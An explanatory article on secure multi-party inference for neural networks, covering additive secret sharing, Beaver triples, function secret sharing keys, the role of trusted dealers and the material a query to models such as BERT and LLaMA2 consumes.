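# Trusted dealers in secure multi-party neural network inference, and the protocols that do without them

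## Running a neural network on secret-shared data

Secure multi-party inference runs a trained neural network on data that none of the computers doing the work can read. Often the network's weights are hidden from them as well. This is needed when one organisation holds the data, another holds the model, and neither will share what it has. For example, a pharmaceutical company may want to score its unpublished drug candidates with another firm's model without revealing their chemical structures, while the other firm wants to keep its weights secret. *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, describes the typical case: a client holds an input x, a server holds a network that computes a function f, and the client should learn f(x) while x stays hidden from the server and f from the client.

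The protocols come from secure multi-party computation (MPC), the branch of cryptography that studies how to compute a joint result from private inputs. Most MPC protocols for neural networks use secret sharing. The owner of a number splits it into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives one to each computer. The computers then calculate on the shares. They can do some steps of a neural network without exchanging any messages. The other steps require communication and account for most of the overhead of secure inference.

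### Additive shares

The parties work with whole numbers modulo 2ᵏ, where k is usually 32 or 64. A sum that reaches 2ᵏ wraps round to zero, as in processor overflow. To share a secret x between two parties, its owner draws x₀ uniformly at random, computes x₁ = x − x₀ modulo 2ᵏ, and sends one number to each party. The two shares add up to x modulo 2ᵏ, but each on its own has the same uniform distribution whatever x is, so neither party can infer anything about x from its share.

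*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in the drug-scoring track of the 2026 iDASH privacy competition. It gives a small example with k = 8, so all sums are modulo 256. The secret is 5. Its owner draws 201 for the first party, which leaves 60 for the second, since 201 + 60 = 261 and 261 is 5 modulo 256. Suppose the parties want to compute 3x + 2, where x is the secret. The first computes 3 × 201 + 2, which is 93 modulo 256. The second computes 3 × 60 = 180 and leaves out the constant, which would otherwise be counted twice. The new shares add up to 273, which is 17 modulo 256, the same as 3 × 5 + 2.

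Parties can perform some operations on secret-shared data without exchanging messages. These *local* operations include adding two shared values, adding a public constant and multiplying by a public constant. Multiplying a shared matrix by a public one is also local, because it only requires multiplying shared values by public constants and adding the results. The parties can therefore evaluate a fully connected or convolutional layer without communicating if its weights are public.

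### Real numbers as integers

Weights and activations are fractions, but shares are integers. Floating-point arithmetic on shares is possible but slow. *SoK* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025) reports that the best protocol for a single floating-point addition takes 49 successive exchanges of messages. Designers use fixed-point encoding instead. They multiply each real number by 2ᶠ, round to the nearest integer and share the result. The last f bits then hold the fraction. With f = 16, the number 1.5 becomes 98,304. Negative numbers take the upper half of the range, so modulo 256, −5 becomes 256 − 5 = 251. The top bit of an encoded number is therefore 1 exactly when the number is negative.

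Multiplying two fixed-point numbers with f fractional bits gives a product with 2f fractional bits. If these bits kept accumulating, they would leave no room for the integer part after a few layers. The parties therefore divide each product by 2ᶠ, a step called truncation.

*SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang) showed that each party can truncate alone by cutting the last f bits off its own share (one of the two negates its share before and after the cut). The result is off by at most one in the last place, except with a probability of 2ᵐ⁺¹⁻ᵏ for a value of size up to 2ᵐ. When this fails, the shares wrap round at the wrong moment and the error is enormous. For k = 64 and f = 16, *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of failure at about |x| × 2⁻³¹ for a product x, and the size of the error at about 2³². A network with ten thousand truncations of values near 1 would then suffer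 one such error in roughly 200,000 runs, which many users could accept, but the failure rate rises in proportion to the size of the values.

Exact truncation avoids the risk, but the parties must then work on the individual bits of the shared value, which takes at least on the order of log k exchanges by Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues' count. They also report that Piranha recommended setting f to 26 fractional bits in a 64-bit range. Bicoptor 2.0 later found that the Piranha experiments had not drawn random values, so the failures never showed up, and recommended 15. Most systems use between 12 and 16.

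### Where the parties need help

Multiplying two shared values is the first real obstacle. Written out, the product is

(x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁) = x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁.

The first party can compute x₀y₀ and the second can compute x₁y₁. Each party holds only one factor of each middle term, x₀y₁ and x₁y₀, and neither can send its factor to the other without revealing a secret. The parties usually hide their factors behind random masks drawn beforehand, using matched random values known as Beaver triples.

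Comparisons are harder still. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, depends on the sign of its input, and no party can read the sign from its own share. In the example modulo 256, the first party holds 201. If the other share is 60, the secret is 5; if it is 50, the secret is 251, which stands for −5. The sign depends on whether the lower bits of the two shares produce a carry when added, so finding it takes information from both parties. The classic method converts the shares into shares of single bits and runs an adder circuit on them. A circuit that handles one bit after another takes about k exchanges, while more complex circuits take fewer exchanges but send more data. A newer method uses function keys, which someone also has to prepare in advance.

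Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, add functions that are harder to compute on secret-shared data than ReLU. The main one is softmax, which turns a row of attention scores into proportions. According to *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the parties must find the largest score, subtract it from every score, take exponentials, and divide each by their sum. Finding the maximum takes a series of comparisons, and the exponential and the division both need approximations built from many multiplications.

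In the drug-scoring competition, the weights were public and only the drug was secret. For each drug, the entry's network performs about 2.6 million multiply-and-add steps on shares, all of them local, and 12,624 comparisons, which account for all the data the two servers exchange. If the weights are secret too, the linear layers also require communication, because no party can compute their products alone.

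### Rounds, bytes and the two phases

A *round* is a point at which a party must wait for a message from another before it can go on. *Latency* is the time a message spends in transit, and *bandwidth* is the amount of data the link carries per second. Pentyala and colleagues combine them in a rule of thumb:

time ≈ local computation + rounds × latency + bytes ÷ bandwidth.

A link of one gigabit per second carries a megabyte in 8 milliseconds, but the number of rounds can affect the running time more than the amount of data. One layer of the drug network takes the maximum over 76 positions. The servers compare the values in pairs, then compare the larger values from each pair, and so on for seven levels of three rounds each. These 21 rounds take about 2 milliseconds if the latency between machines is 0.1 milliseconds, and more than a second if it is 50 milliseconds. All comparisons on the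 same level share their rounds, as do all inputs in a batch, so the number of rounds grows with the depth of a network and hardly at all with its width.

Much of the work does not depend on the input, so protocol designers do as much of it as they can in advance. In the *offline phase*, before the inputs are known, someone prepares random values. The *online phase* begins when the inputs arrive and uses up these values. Published speeds often cover only the online phase. The competition entry took under 10 milliseconds per prediction on average, measured from when the servers held shares of the drugs to when they held shares of the predictions. The organisers did not time the preparation.

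### Who runs the computers

In one common deployment, the client and the model owner run the protocol together and need no other organisation, which suits a company that sells predictions to customers. The client has to stay connected and do much of the work, which Li and colleagues note is a burden on low-power devices such as phones. The model owner knows the weights W in the clear, which simplifies the linear layers, but they still need some joint computation. If the activations X are split into X₀ at the client and X₁ at the owner, the owner can compute WX₁ alone, but computing WX₀ involves both parties because the owner holds W and the client holds X₀.

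In the other deployment, the computation runs on two servers whose operators are trusted not to collude. Mohassel and Zhang used this arrangement to train models on the pooled data of many clients, who send shares to the two servers in a set-up phase and then take no further part. For inference, the model owner can share the weights in the same way, so that neither server has the input or the model in the clear, and every linear layer becomes a product of two shared matrices. Each server then returns its share of the prediction to the client, who adds the two. The servers might belong to two cloud providers, or one to the model owner and one to an independent body. Outsourced computation of this kind was in use before it was applied to neural networks, and Dalskov, Escudero and Keller (2021), in *Fantastic Four*, mention sugar-beet auctions and wage statistics among the earlier applications.

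### What "secure" means, and against whom

*Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) explains the standard definition of security, which compares a protocol's real execution with an imaginary one. In the imaginary execution, an incorruptible outsider collects every party's input, computes the function and gives each party its output. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in the real execution than in the imaginary one. In particular, no party learns more than it could work out from its own input and output.

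A trusted dealer, which is easily confused with this outsider, is an actual machine that somebody has to run. It supplies random values to the parties and never receives an input, whereas the outsider receives all the inputs and exists only in the definition.

The definition covers what parties learn from the process of computing, but not what they can infer from the result. In Lindell's example, two people securely compute the average of their salaries, and each can then work out the other's. Similarly, a client who can query a model enough times can learn a good deal about it from the answers, however good the protocol. The values a protocol reveals during the computation can also leak information. Xie and colleagues examined systems for jointly fine-tuning a language model, some of which reveal intermediate results to the data owner. From the hidden representations of 32 samples, they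 built a copy of the secret adapter, the small set of weights being trained, that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. The systems' security proofs remained valid because they had allowed for the disclosure of these intermediate results.

Any security claim also assumes a particular kind of attacker. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from everything it receives. A *malicious* party may deviate from the protocol in any way, for instance by sending false shares. Most protocols for neural networks protect only against semi-honest parties, since protecting against malicious ones requires extra checks. Lindell calls the semi-honest model rather weak and often insufficient, though it does rule out accidental leaks.

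The *corruption threshold* t is the largest number of the n computing parties that an attacker can control without breaking the protocol's guarantees. If t < n/2, there is an *honest majority*, and protocols exist that deliver the correct output to everyone whatever the corrupt parties do. Without an honest majority, a cheater can in general prevent the honest parties from getting a result. Protocols that rely on an honest majority also tend to be faster. Two-party protocols cannot rely on one, because a majority of two is both parties. They therefore protect against one corrupt party, and if both parties pool their shares, they can add them up and read all the data.

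### Three settings

Li and colleagues sort the protocols for transformers by who takes part, and the same division serves for neural networks in general.

| Setting | Who computes on the data | Who may be corrupt | Who supplies the matched random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties | Two parties | Either one | The two parties themselves |
| Two parties with a dealer | Two parties | Either one, but never the dealer | The dealer |
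| Three parties, honest majority | Three parties | Any one of the three | The three parties themselves |

The second and third settings each add a machine. A dealer stays outside the computation and holds no share of the data, but it is the one machine that has to be honest. With three computing parties, any one can be corrupt as long as the other two are honest, but each holds shares of the data, and in the usual schemes any two can reconstruct it. In both settings, the extra machine removes the bottleneck of the plain two-party setting. Li and colleagues found that every two-party system they surveyed had to make matrix products more efficient, while in systems with a dealer or a third party the non-linear functions had become the main source of overhead. They add that critics sometimes consider both assumptions, the trusted dealer and the servers that do not collude, unrealistic.

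The helper makes it easier to supply *correlated randomness*, which consists of random values that look independent to each party but satisfy a joint relation. Two-party products and comparisons use large amounts of it. One party cannot draw these values for both, because that party would know every mask and could subtract the masks from whatever the other revealed. Either someone outside the computation must draw the values, or the parties must generate them together without either seeing all of them. Anyone choosing or judging a secure inference protocol must therefore determine who generates the correlated randomness and what happens if that party cannot be trusted.

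## What the dealer supplies, and how much one inference uses

A trusted dealer supplies random numbers for multiplications and function keys for comparisons. The numbers take up little space once compressed, even for the large matrix products of a language model. The keys compress less well, and one query to a small transformer uses about 17 gigabytes of them per party.

### Beaver triples

Two parties who hold shares of x and y can multiply the two values using one *Beaver triple*, a device that Donald Beaver described in 1991. The dealer draws a and b uniformly at random, computes c = ab, and gives each party one share of each of the three numbers.

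When the inputs arrive, each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The parties then exchange the results and add them up, which cryptographers call *opening* a shared value. Both now know

d = x − a and e = y − b.

Neither party knows a or b, so d and e look like uniformly random numbers and give away nothing about x or y. Since x = d + a and y = e + b, the product is

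xy = (d + a)(e + b) = ab + db + ea + de = c + db + ea + de.

Both parties know d and e, and they hold shares of a, b and c. Each can therefore locally compute its share of c + db + ea, and one of them adds the public number de to its share. The multiplication takes one round, in which each party sends two numbers.

For example, two parties might hold shares of x = 7 and y = 11 and want shares of their product modulo 256. The dealer draws a = 100 and b = 50 and computes c = ab = 5,000, which is 136 modulo 256. The first party's shares of a, b and c are 30, 200 and 10, and the second party's are 70, 106 and 126. The parties open d = x − a = 7 − 100 = 163 and e = y − b = 11 − 50 = 217, both modulo 256. The first party computes 10 + 163 × 200 + 217 × 30 + 163 × 217, which is 251 modulo 256. The second computes 126 + 163 × 106 + 217 × 70, which is 82 modulo 256. The two results add up to 333,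 which is 77 modulo 256, the product of 7 and 11.

Sent in full, a triple of 64-bit numbers takes 48 bytes, for six shares of 8 bytes each. The dealer can cut this to 8 bytes with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no practical computation can distinguish from true randomness. The first party gets a 16-byte seed and expands it into its shares of a, b and c. The second party gets a different seed and expands it into its shares of a and b. The dealer, who knows both seeds, computes the second party's share of c so that c equals the product of a and b, and sends it. In the example, the first party's seed would produce 30, 200 and 10, the second party's seed would produce 70 and 106, and the dealer would send only 126.

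The same two seeds serve for millions of triples, so their size hardly matters. Expanding shares from seeds does weaken the guarantee slightly, because an attacker who breaks the generator can learn the secret. Truly random shares would hide it even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

### One triple for a whole matrix product

A neural network multiplies matrices, so a dealer who prepared a separate triple for every scalar product would waste most of the effort. BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, represents a 128-token text as a 128 × 768 matrix X. One of its layers multiplies X by a 768 × 768 weight matrix W. This takes 128 × 768 × 768 = 75,497,472 scalar products, and the triples would take up 604 MB even at 8 bytes each.

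A *matrix triple* does the same job with far less. The dealer draws random matrices A and B, of the same shapes as X and W, and computes C = AB. The parties open D = X − A and E = W − B, and the same algebra gives

XW = C + DB + AE + DE,

where the order of the factors now matters. The seeds produce everything except the second party's share of C. That share has 128 × 768 = 98,304 elements, or about 0.79 MB, which is 768 times less than the scalar triples need. The saving comes from masking each entry of X only once, although it takes part in 768 products.

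Online, each party sends its shares of D and E, about 5.5 MB, most of which is the masked weight matrix. Because the weights stay the same between queries, the parties can open W − B once and keep it, provided the dealer pairs the same B with a fresh A and C for every query. Each party then sends 0.79 MB online for each further product.

### Truncation

The parties must still truncate each entry of the product by dividing it by 2ᶠ. Mohassel and Zhang's local method needs no dealer but occasionally fails. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024), which runs transformers on two servers with a dealer, avoids this method because of these failures and because other researchers had shown that it does not meet the standard simulation-based definition of security.

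With a dealer's help, the parties can truncate exactly. The dealer draws a mask r and shares it, and the parties open x̂ = x + r. Write [statement] for 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For a value x between 0 and 2ᵏ,

⌊x/2ᶠ⌋ = ⌊x̂/2ᶠ⌋ − ⌊r/2ᶠ⌋ + 2ᵏ⁻ᶠ · [x̂ < r] − [x̂ mod 2ᶠ < r mod 2ᶠ].

The parties can compute ⌊x̂/2ᶠ⌋ themselves, and the dealer gives them shares of ⌊r/2ᶠ⌋. The bracket [x̂ < r] is 1 if x + r wrapped round and 0 otherwise. If x lies in the lower half of the range, the sum wrapped exactly when the top bit of r is 1 and the top bit of x̂ is 0, so the dealer only needs to supply shares of r's top bit for this term. The same method works for negative numbers if the parties add a constant before truncating and subtract its truncated value afterwards.

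The final bracket corrects for a borrow from the low bits. With k = 8, f = 2, x = 13 and r = 103, the parties open 116. The whole parts give 29 − 25 = 4, but the low bits of 116 are 0, which is less than the 3 in the low bits of 103, so the correction subtracts 1. The result is 3, which is 13/4 rounded down. Some protocols omit this correction and accept an error of one in the last place. To include it, the parties must compare a number they both know with one that only the dealer knows, which requires a function key.

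### Splitting a function into two keys

*Function secret sharing* (FSS) does for a function what secret sharing does for a number. *Function Secret Sharing and Homomorphic Secret Sharing*, a survey chapter from 2021, defines it by two algorithms. Gen takes a description of a function g and produces two keys, k₀ and k₁. Eval takes a key and an input z, and the two parties' results add up to the function's value:

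Eval(k₀, z) + Eval(k₁, z) = g(z) for every z.

A single key reveals nothing about g beyond public facts such as the length of its inputs and the type of its outputs. FSS hides the function but not the input, because both parties must evaluate their keys at the same z.

The simplest scheme shares the function's table of values entry by entry. Pentyala and colleagues illustrate it with a function on the numbers 0 to 7 that is 1 for inputs below 6 and 0 otherwise. The dealer fills one table with eight random numbers modulo 256 and chooses the other so that corresponding entries add up to the function's values modulo 256. At z = 5, the first party reads 3 and the second reads 254, and 3 + 254 = 257, which is 1 modulo 256. Neither party can tell from its own table where the function changes from 1 to 0.

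For 32-bit inputs and outputs, each table would take up 17 GB and could be used for only one comparison. Practical FSS replaces the table with a short key, which the survey describes as a compressed share of the table. Short keys work only for functions with a simple structure, and they hide the function only from attackers with limited computing power. Functions that single out one point or one threshold are enough for neural networks.

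### The tree inside a key

A *distributed point function* (DPF) is FSS for a function that equals β at one hidden point α and 0 everywhere else. Its key describes a binary tree with one leaf per input. The bits of an input give the path from the root to its leaf, with 0 for left and 1 for right.

Each party starts at the root with its own random seed and a *control bit*, which is 0 for the first party and 1 for the second. A pseudorandom generator turns each seed into a new seed and control bit for the left child and another pair for the right. Without correction, the two parties' trees would be unrelated, so the key contains a *correction word* for each level. This word is the same for both parties, and a party applies it only where its control bit is 1.

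The dealer chooses the correction words so that the parties hold unrelated seeds and opposite control bits at every node on the path to α, and identical seeds and control bits at every other node.

For example, suppose the seeds are 4 bits long and the path to α turns left at one level. The first party's seed expands to 1010 on the left and 0110 on the right, and the second party's to 0011 and 1101. The right child is off the path, so its two seeds must become equal. The dealer computes their exclusive or (XOR), which has a 1 wherever they differ, and gets the correction 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011. Only the second party has control bit 1, so only it XORs the correction into both of its children. Its right seed becomes 1101 ⊕ 1011 = 0110, which matches the first party's. Its left seed becomes 0011 ⊕ 1011 = 1000, which still differs from the first party's 1010. Two further correction bits set the control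 bits in the same way.

Once the path to z leaves the path to α, the two parties hold the same state, and their states stay identical because either both apply a correction or neither does. At the leaf, each party converts its seed into a number and the second party negates its result, so the two results sum to zero. At α, the seeds differ, and a final output correction makes the results add up to β. Each party sees only its own random seed and correction words that look random to it, so it cannot tell which leaf is α.

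A DPF key for 32-bit inputs and a 32-bit output contains a 128-bit seed, 32 correction words of 130 bits each and a 32-bit output correction:

128 + 32 × 130 + 32 = 4,320 bits, or 540 bytes.

If the output is a single bit, the tree can stop seven levels early, because one 128-bit block then holds the outputs for 128 neighbouring inputs. Gupta and colleagues use slightly shorter seeds, and their formula gives about 435 bytes for 32-bit inputs. The dealer can make a triple much smaller by sending seeds instead of numbers, but this doesn't work for correction words, because each one depends on both parties' seeds and neither party can derive it alone.

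### From a point to a threshold

For comparisons the parties need a *distributed comparison function* (DCF), which equals β for every input below a hidden threshold α and 0 for all other inputs. The usual construction takes the tree of a DPF and adds a small value correction at each level. To evaluate the key at z, a party walks from the root to the leaf z and adds a number to a running total at every step. The comparison is undecided while the paths to z and α coincide. If z turns left where α turns right, z is smaller, and the correction makes the parties' totals add up to β. In the opposite case, they add up to 0. Below the fork the parties have identical seeds, so whatever they add later cancels.

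The drug-scoring system of Pentyala and colleagues compares 63-bit numbers and needs only one bit of output. A key for this comparison contains a seed and 63 correction words of 131 bits each, a little over a kilobyte in all. Evaluating the key once takes 63 steps, each of which uses the result of the previous step.

An ordinary DPF also works for comparisons. The parties' control bits differ at a node exactly when α lies beneath it. The inputs up to z make up at most one complete subtree per level, plus the leaf z. If each party XORs its control bits at the roots of these subtrees and at the leaf z, the two results differ exactly when α is at most z. Gupta and colleagues build all their comparisons on DPF keys. Their test for the sign of a number evaluates one DPF key once, where earlier protocols evaluated a DCF key twice, and this cuts the online computation by a factor of more than four.

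### Masked inputs, and a worked ReLU

The parties can evaluate function keys only at a public input, but the values inside the network are secret, so the dealer supplies a mask, much as it does for multiplication. To apply g to a secret x, the dealer draws a random r, gives the parties shares of r, and makes keys for the shifted function that takes z to g(z − r). The parties open x̂ = x + r, which reveals nothing about x, and evaluate their keys at x̂. Their results add up to g(x̂ − r) = g(x).

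In the system of Gupta and colleagues, the keys also add a fresh mask r′ to the output, so the parties hold shares of g(x) + r′. They open this sum and use it as the public input of the next operation. An operation that needs only one function key therefore takes one round.

Pentyala and colleagues use a masked comparison to compute ReLU, for which the parties need the sign of x, its top bit. Since x = x̂ − r, they can work it out from x̂. Subtracting r flips the top bit of x̂ if the top bit of r is 1. It flips that bit once more if the subtraction of the lower bits borrows, which happens when the lower bits of x̂ form a smaller number than the lower bits of r. In symbols,

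top(x) = top(x̂) ⊕ top(r) ⊕ [low(x̂) < low(r)].

Everyone knows top(x̂). The dealer supplies two bits whose XOR is top(r), and a DCF with threshold low(r) does the comparison.

Suppose r = 100, with arithmetic modulo 256. The dealer splits r into shares 30 and 70, splits its top bit, 0, into shares 0 and 0, and makes DCF keys for the threshold 100. It also supplies two Beaver triples. The table shows how the protocol runs if the secret is 5 and if it is −5.

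| Step | x = 5 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| The parties hold shares of x | 201 and 60 | 201 and 50 |
| They open x̂ = x + 100 (round 1) | 105 | 95 |
| The lower bits of x̂ form a number below 100 | No | Yes |
| DCF results, for example | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Each party's bit for "x is not negative" | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| They convert the bits to additive shares of b (round 2) | b = 1 | b = 0 |
| They multiply b by x (round 3) | 5 | 0 |

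Each party gets its bit in the fifth row by XORing its DCF result with its piece of r's top bit. The first party also flips the outcome, because top(x̂) is 0 in both cases and b is the opposite of the sign bit. The conversion in the second round uses the identity b = b₀ + b₁ − 2b₀b₁, where b₀ and b₁ are the parties' bits. Computing b₀b₁ uses up one triple, and multiplying by x uses up the other.

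At 64 bits, each server sends 40 bytes per ReLU. Each ReLU also requires the server to have an 8-byte share of the mask, 48 bytes of triples if the dealer does not compress them, and a DCF key of about 1,050 bytes. One drug prediction takes 12,624 comparisons, so each server sends about half a megabyte and uses about 13 MB of keys. For 100,000 drugs the keys exceed a terabyte, far more than a GPU can hold, so the system loads them in batches.

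### Lookup tables for smooth functions

Transformers also use smooth functions, which the parties compute using comparisons and small lookup tables. GELU, a common activation function, is nearly the same as ReLU. Gupta and colleagues found that with 12 fractional bits, the two differ only between −4 and 4. Their protocol computes ReLU and subtracts a correction read from a public table of 256 entries.

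To read entry x of a table without revealing x, the parties use a DPF that equals 1 at the mask r and 0 elsewhere. They open x̂ = x + r and evaluate their keys at x̂ − i for every position i in the table. The results are shares of 1 where i = x and shares of 0 elsewhere. Each party multiplies its results by the table entries and adds them up to get a share of entry x.

The parties have to go through the entire table for each lookup, so the table must be small. The exponential in softmax takes a 16-bit input, so a single table would need 65,536 entries. Gupta and colleagues split the input into an upper and a lower half. Because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, the parties can look up each half in its own table of 256 entries and multiply the two results.

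### What one query uses

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one query to BERT-base with 128 tokens needs 17.1 GB of offline material, and one to LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, needs 256 GB. More than 90% of the material is DPF keys. Xue, Li and colleagues took the figures from an earlier paper on a hardware accelerator and do not say whether the totals cover one party or both.

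Gupta and colleagues report almost the same measurements, which point to one party. The table compares the two sets of measurements for inputs of 128 tokens.

| Model | Gupta and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 14.29 GB | – |
| BERT-base (110 million) | 16.84 GB | 17.1 GB |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 76.19 GB | 76.4 GB |
| LLaMA2-7B | 255.41 GB | 256 GB |
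| LLaMA2-13B | 419.01 GB | – |

Gupta and colleagues define key size as the number of bits needed to store one key, and each party holds one key from every pair. They report that transferring BERT-base's keys takes 14.33 seconds, which is the time needed to send 16.84 GB over their link of 9.4 gigabits per second.

Their formulas for the individual protocols also imply that the published figure covers only one party. With 50-bit numbers and 12 fractional bits, one party's material for a general truncation comes to 666 bytes. The matrix products in BERT-base yield 14.2 million numbers for a text of 128 tokens, and truncating all of them takes 9.4 GB. The 4.7 million GELUs add about 3 GB and the softmax layers just under 4 GB. These alone come to about 16 GB for one party, so a total for both would be nearly twice the published figure. A dealer who sends each party its complete keys therefore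 sends about 34 GB per query. The dealer could send less because the correction words are the same in both keys.

By this count, more than half of the material is used to round the results of matrix products, and less than a fifth is used for the activation function. The products themselves need very little. With seeds, the dealer must send only about 113 MB for BERT-base's matrix triples. GPT-2 has the same dimensions as BERT-base but needs less material, because each token attends only to the tokens before it, so the parties can skip the maximum and the exponential for half of the attention scores.

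The amount of material a query needs also depends on how the protocol combines operations. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a compiler that turns each such function into two batched key evaluations. One returns all the comparison bits the function needs, and the other looks up the coefficients for the interval that contains x. The keys are 20 to 24% smaller than those of Gupta and colleagues, which would reduce the keys for BERT-base to about 13 GB per party. All these figures assume semi-honest parties; authenticated keys, which guard against cheating, are larger.

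### Why everything is single-use

The parties have to discard a mask once they have used it. If they opened x + r for one value and x′ + r for another, anyone who saw both could subtract them and learn x − x′. In the ReLU example, the parties opened 105 for the secret 5 and 95 for the secret −5. If these had been two values in the same network, each party could have learned that the secrets differ by 10. The rule also applies within a single query, and Ma and colleagues give every element of every intermediate result its own mask.

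A function key encodes one mask, so the parties must discard the key when they discard the mask. The same is true of a Beaver triple, whose a and b are themselves masks. The size of the keys must not depend on the mask either. When the dealer shifts an interval of possible inputs by the mask r, the interval may wrap past the top of the range and split in two. If the dealer supplied an extra comparison only in that case, the parties could infer something about r. Ma and colleagues' compiler avoids this by fixing the number and width of the comparisons from the public function alone.

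The parties can reuse a mask only if doing so reveals nothing new. A fixed weight matrix W can keep its mask B because W − B is the same every time. Gupta and colleagues' GPU protocol for GELU also reuses a mask. It compares one hidden value with three constants by evaluating a single DPF key three times, at shifted versions of the same public number. This makes the material for a GELU 1.8 times smaller than in their CPU protocol.

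Activations change with every input, so the dealer must supply almost all of the material anew for each query. A thousand queries to BERT-base would use about 17 terabytes per party. For LLaMA2-7B, the 255 GB cover one pass over 128 tokens, which predicts only the next word. A longer answer needs more passes, each with new keys.

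## Why so many inference protocols assume a dealer

As far as anyone knows, two parties cannot make Beaver triples or function keys without public-key cryptography, which is far slower than ordinary arithmetic. A third machine, the dealer, can produce the same values with a random number generator and some simple computation. Many designers of inference protocols therefore assume a dealer, although Beaver had the computing parties make the triples themselves.

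### From one-time tables to a trusted initializer

In the protocols of the 1980s, every multiplication of two shared values took several rounds, in which the parties shared further values and proved that they had done so correctly. To save rounds, Beaver (1992) moved this work to the start in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization*. The parties choose random inputs for all multiplications in the circuit and multiply them all at once. When the real inputs arrive, the parties go through the circuit level by level and publish only the differences between the random values and the real ones. If sharing takes S rounds, a multiplication takes M rounds and the circuit has D levels, the total falls from S + DM + 1 rounds to S + M + D. With S = 1, M = 4 and D = 100, the parties need 105 rounds instead of 402.

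Beaver called the list of prepared products a *one-time table*, after the one-time pad, a random key that encrypts a single message. The parties make the table themselves. Each party contributes random numbers, and together they multiply the sums of those numbers using one of the older, slower protocols. Those protocols require an honest majority, so two parties cannot use them.

Two parties can instead use *oblivious transfer* (OT), in which a receiver obtains one of a sender's two messages. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. In 1995, Beaver showed that the parties can do most of the computation in advance, on random data. This leaves the sender with two random strings, s₀ and s₁, and the receiver with a random bit c and the matching string. When the receiver later wants message b, it sends e = b ⊕ c. The sender masks message 0 with sₑ and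 message 1 with the other string, and sends both. The receiver can unmask only the message it wanted. Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues note in *On the Power of Correlated Randomness in Secure Computation* (2013) that this second step is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The second step doesn't depend on who prepared the random strings, so the parties can also get them from someone else. In *Commodity-Based Cryptography*, Beaver (1997) proposed that they buy correlated randomness from several outside servers. The servers work only before the inputs are known and need no information about one another. The scheme remains secure as long as most of them are honest.

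A *trusted initializer* is a single supplier that everyone trusts. *Constructions and Bounds for Unconditionally Secure Commitment Schemes* (Blundo, Masucci and colleagues, 2000) credits Rivest with using one for commitments, in which a party fixes a value now and reveals it later. The idea later spread to machine learning. *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (De Cock, Dowsley and colleagues, 2020) uses an initializer to train a model on gene data held by several owners, and cites five earlier machine-learning papers that had used one. *Efficient Server-Aided 2PC for Mobile Phones* (Mohassel, Orobets and Riva, 2016) gives an outside server a different role, relying on it not to collude with either party so that a protocol secure against malicious parties can be light enough for phones.

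### What two parties cannot do alone

The difficulty with middle terms such as x₀y₁ arises even when both factors are single bits, whose product is their logical AND. Suppose Alice holds a bit x and Bob holds a bit y. Alice should learn x AND y and nothing more, and Bob should learn nothing.

*A Quantitative Approach to Reductions in Secure Computation* (Beimel and Malkin, 2003) gives a test for whether two semi-honest parties can compute a function with perfect security and no outside help. List the function's values in a table, with a row for each value of one party's input x and a column for each value of the other's input y. The parties cannot compute the function if two columns agree in one row and differ in another. In the table for AND, the row for x = 0 contains 0 and 0, and the row for x = 1 contains 0 and 1, so the parties cannot compute AND under these conditions.

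Bob must not learn x, so for any given y, the messages he and Alice exchange must have the same probability distribution whether x is 0 or 1. If x is 0, Alice must not learn y, so the distribution must also be the same for both values of y. It is therefore the same for all four combinations of inputs. But if x is 1, Alice has to work out y from the messages, which is impossible because their distribution does not depend on y. Her own random choices do not help, because Bob's input affects her only through the messages.

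The same limit applies to OT, since one OT is enough to compute an AND. The sender offers the messages 0 and x, and the receiver asks for message number y and gets x AND y. Beaver (1996), in *Correlated Pseudorandomness and the Complexity of Private Computations*, proved that parties with unlimited computing power cannot even turn m OTs into m + 1.

If attackers have limited computing power, the distributions may differ as long as no practical computation can detect the difference. The parties must then assume that some problem is hard. One of the weakest assumptions in cryptography is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. These are enough to build pseudorandom generators, private-key encryption and digital signatures, but probably not oblivious transfer (OT).

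The evidence comes from *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* (Impagliazzo and Rudich, 1990), which is about key agreement, where two strangers settle on a secret key over a public line. Parties who have OT can also agree on a key, so ruling out key agreement rules out OT. Impagliazzo and Rudich imagined a world in which everyone can query a random permutation, which is an ideal one-way function. If P = NP, an eavesdropper can break every key agreement protocol in that world. Proving that a key agreement or OT protocol is secure when it uses an arbitrary one-way permutation only as a black box, which returns outputs for inputs, would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, an open problem.

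The idea behind the proof is easiest to see without the permutation. The eavesdropper picks at random one of the computations that Alice could have performed, given the conversation, and takes the key from it, which is quick if P = NP. The eavesdropper's key then matches Bob's exactly as often as Alice's does.

*Limits on the Usefulness of Random Oracles*, a later paper by Haitner, Omri and Zarosim, applies more directly to a dealer's work. It considers tasks in which two semi-honest parties have no private inputs, and finds that, to a large extent, a random function helps only with tasks the parties could do securely without it. Making a Beaver triple is such a task, since the parties start with no private inputs and end up with matched random values. Two parties with only a good hash function therefore probably could not make triples.

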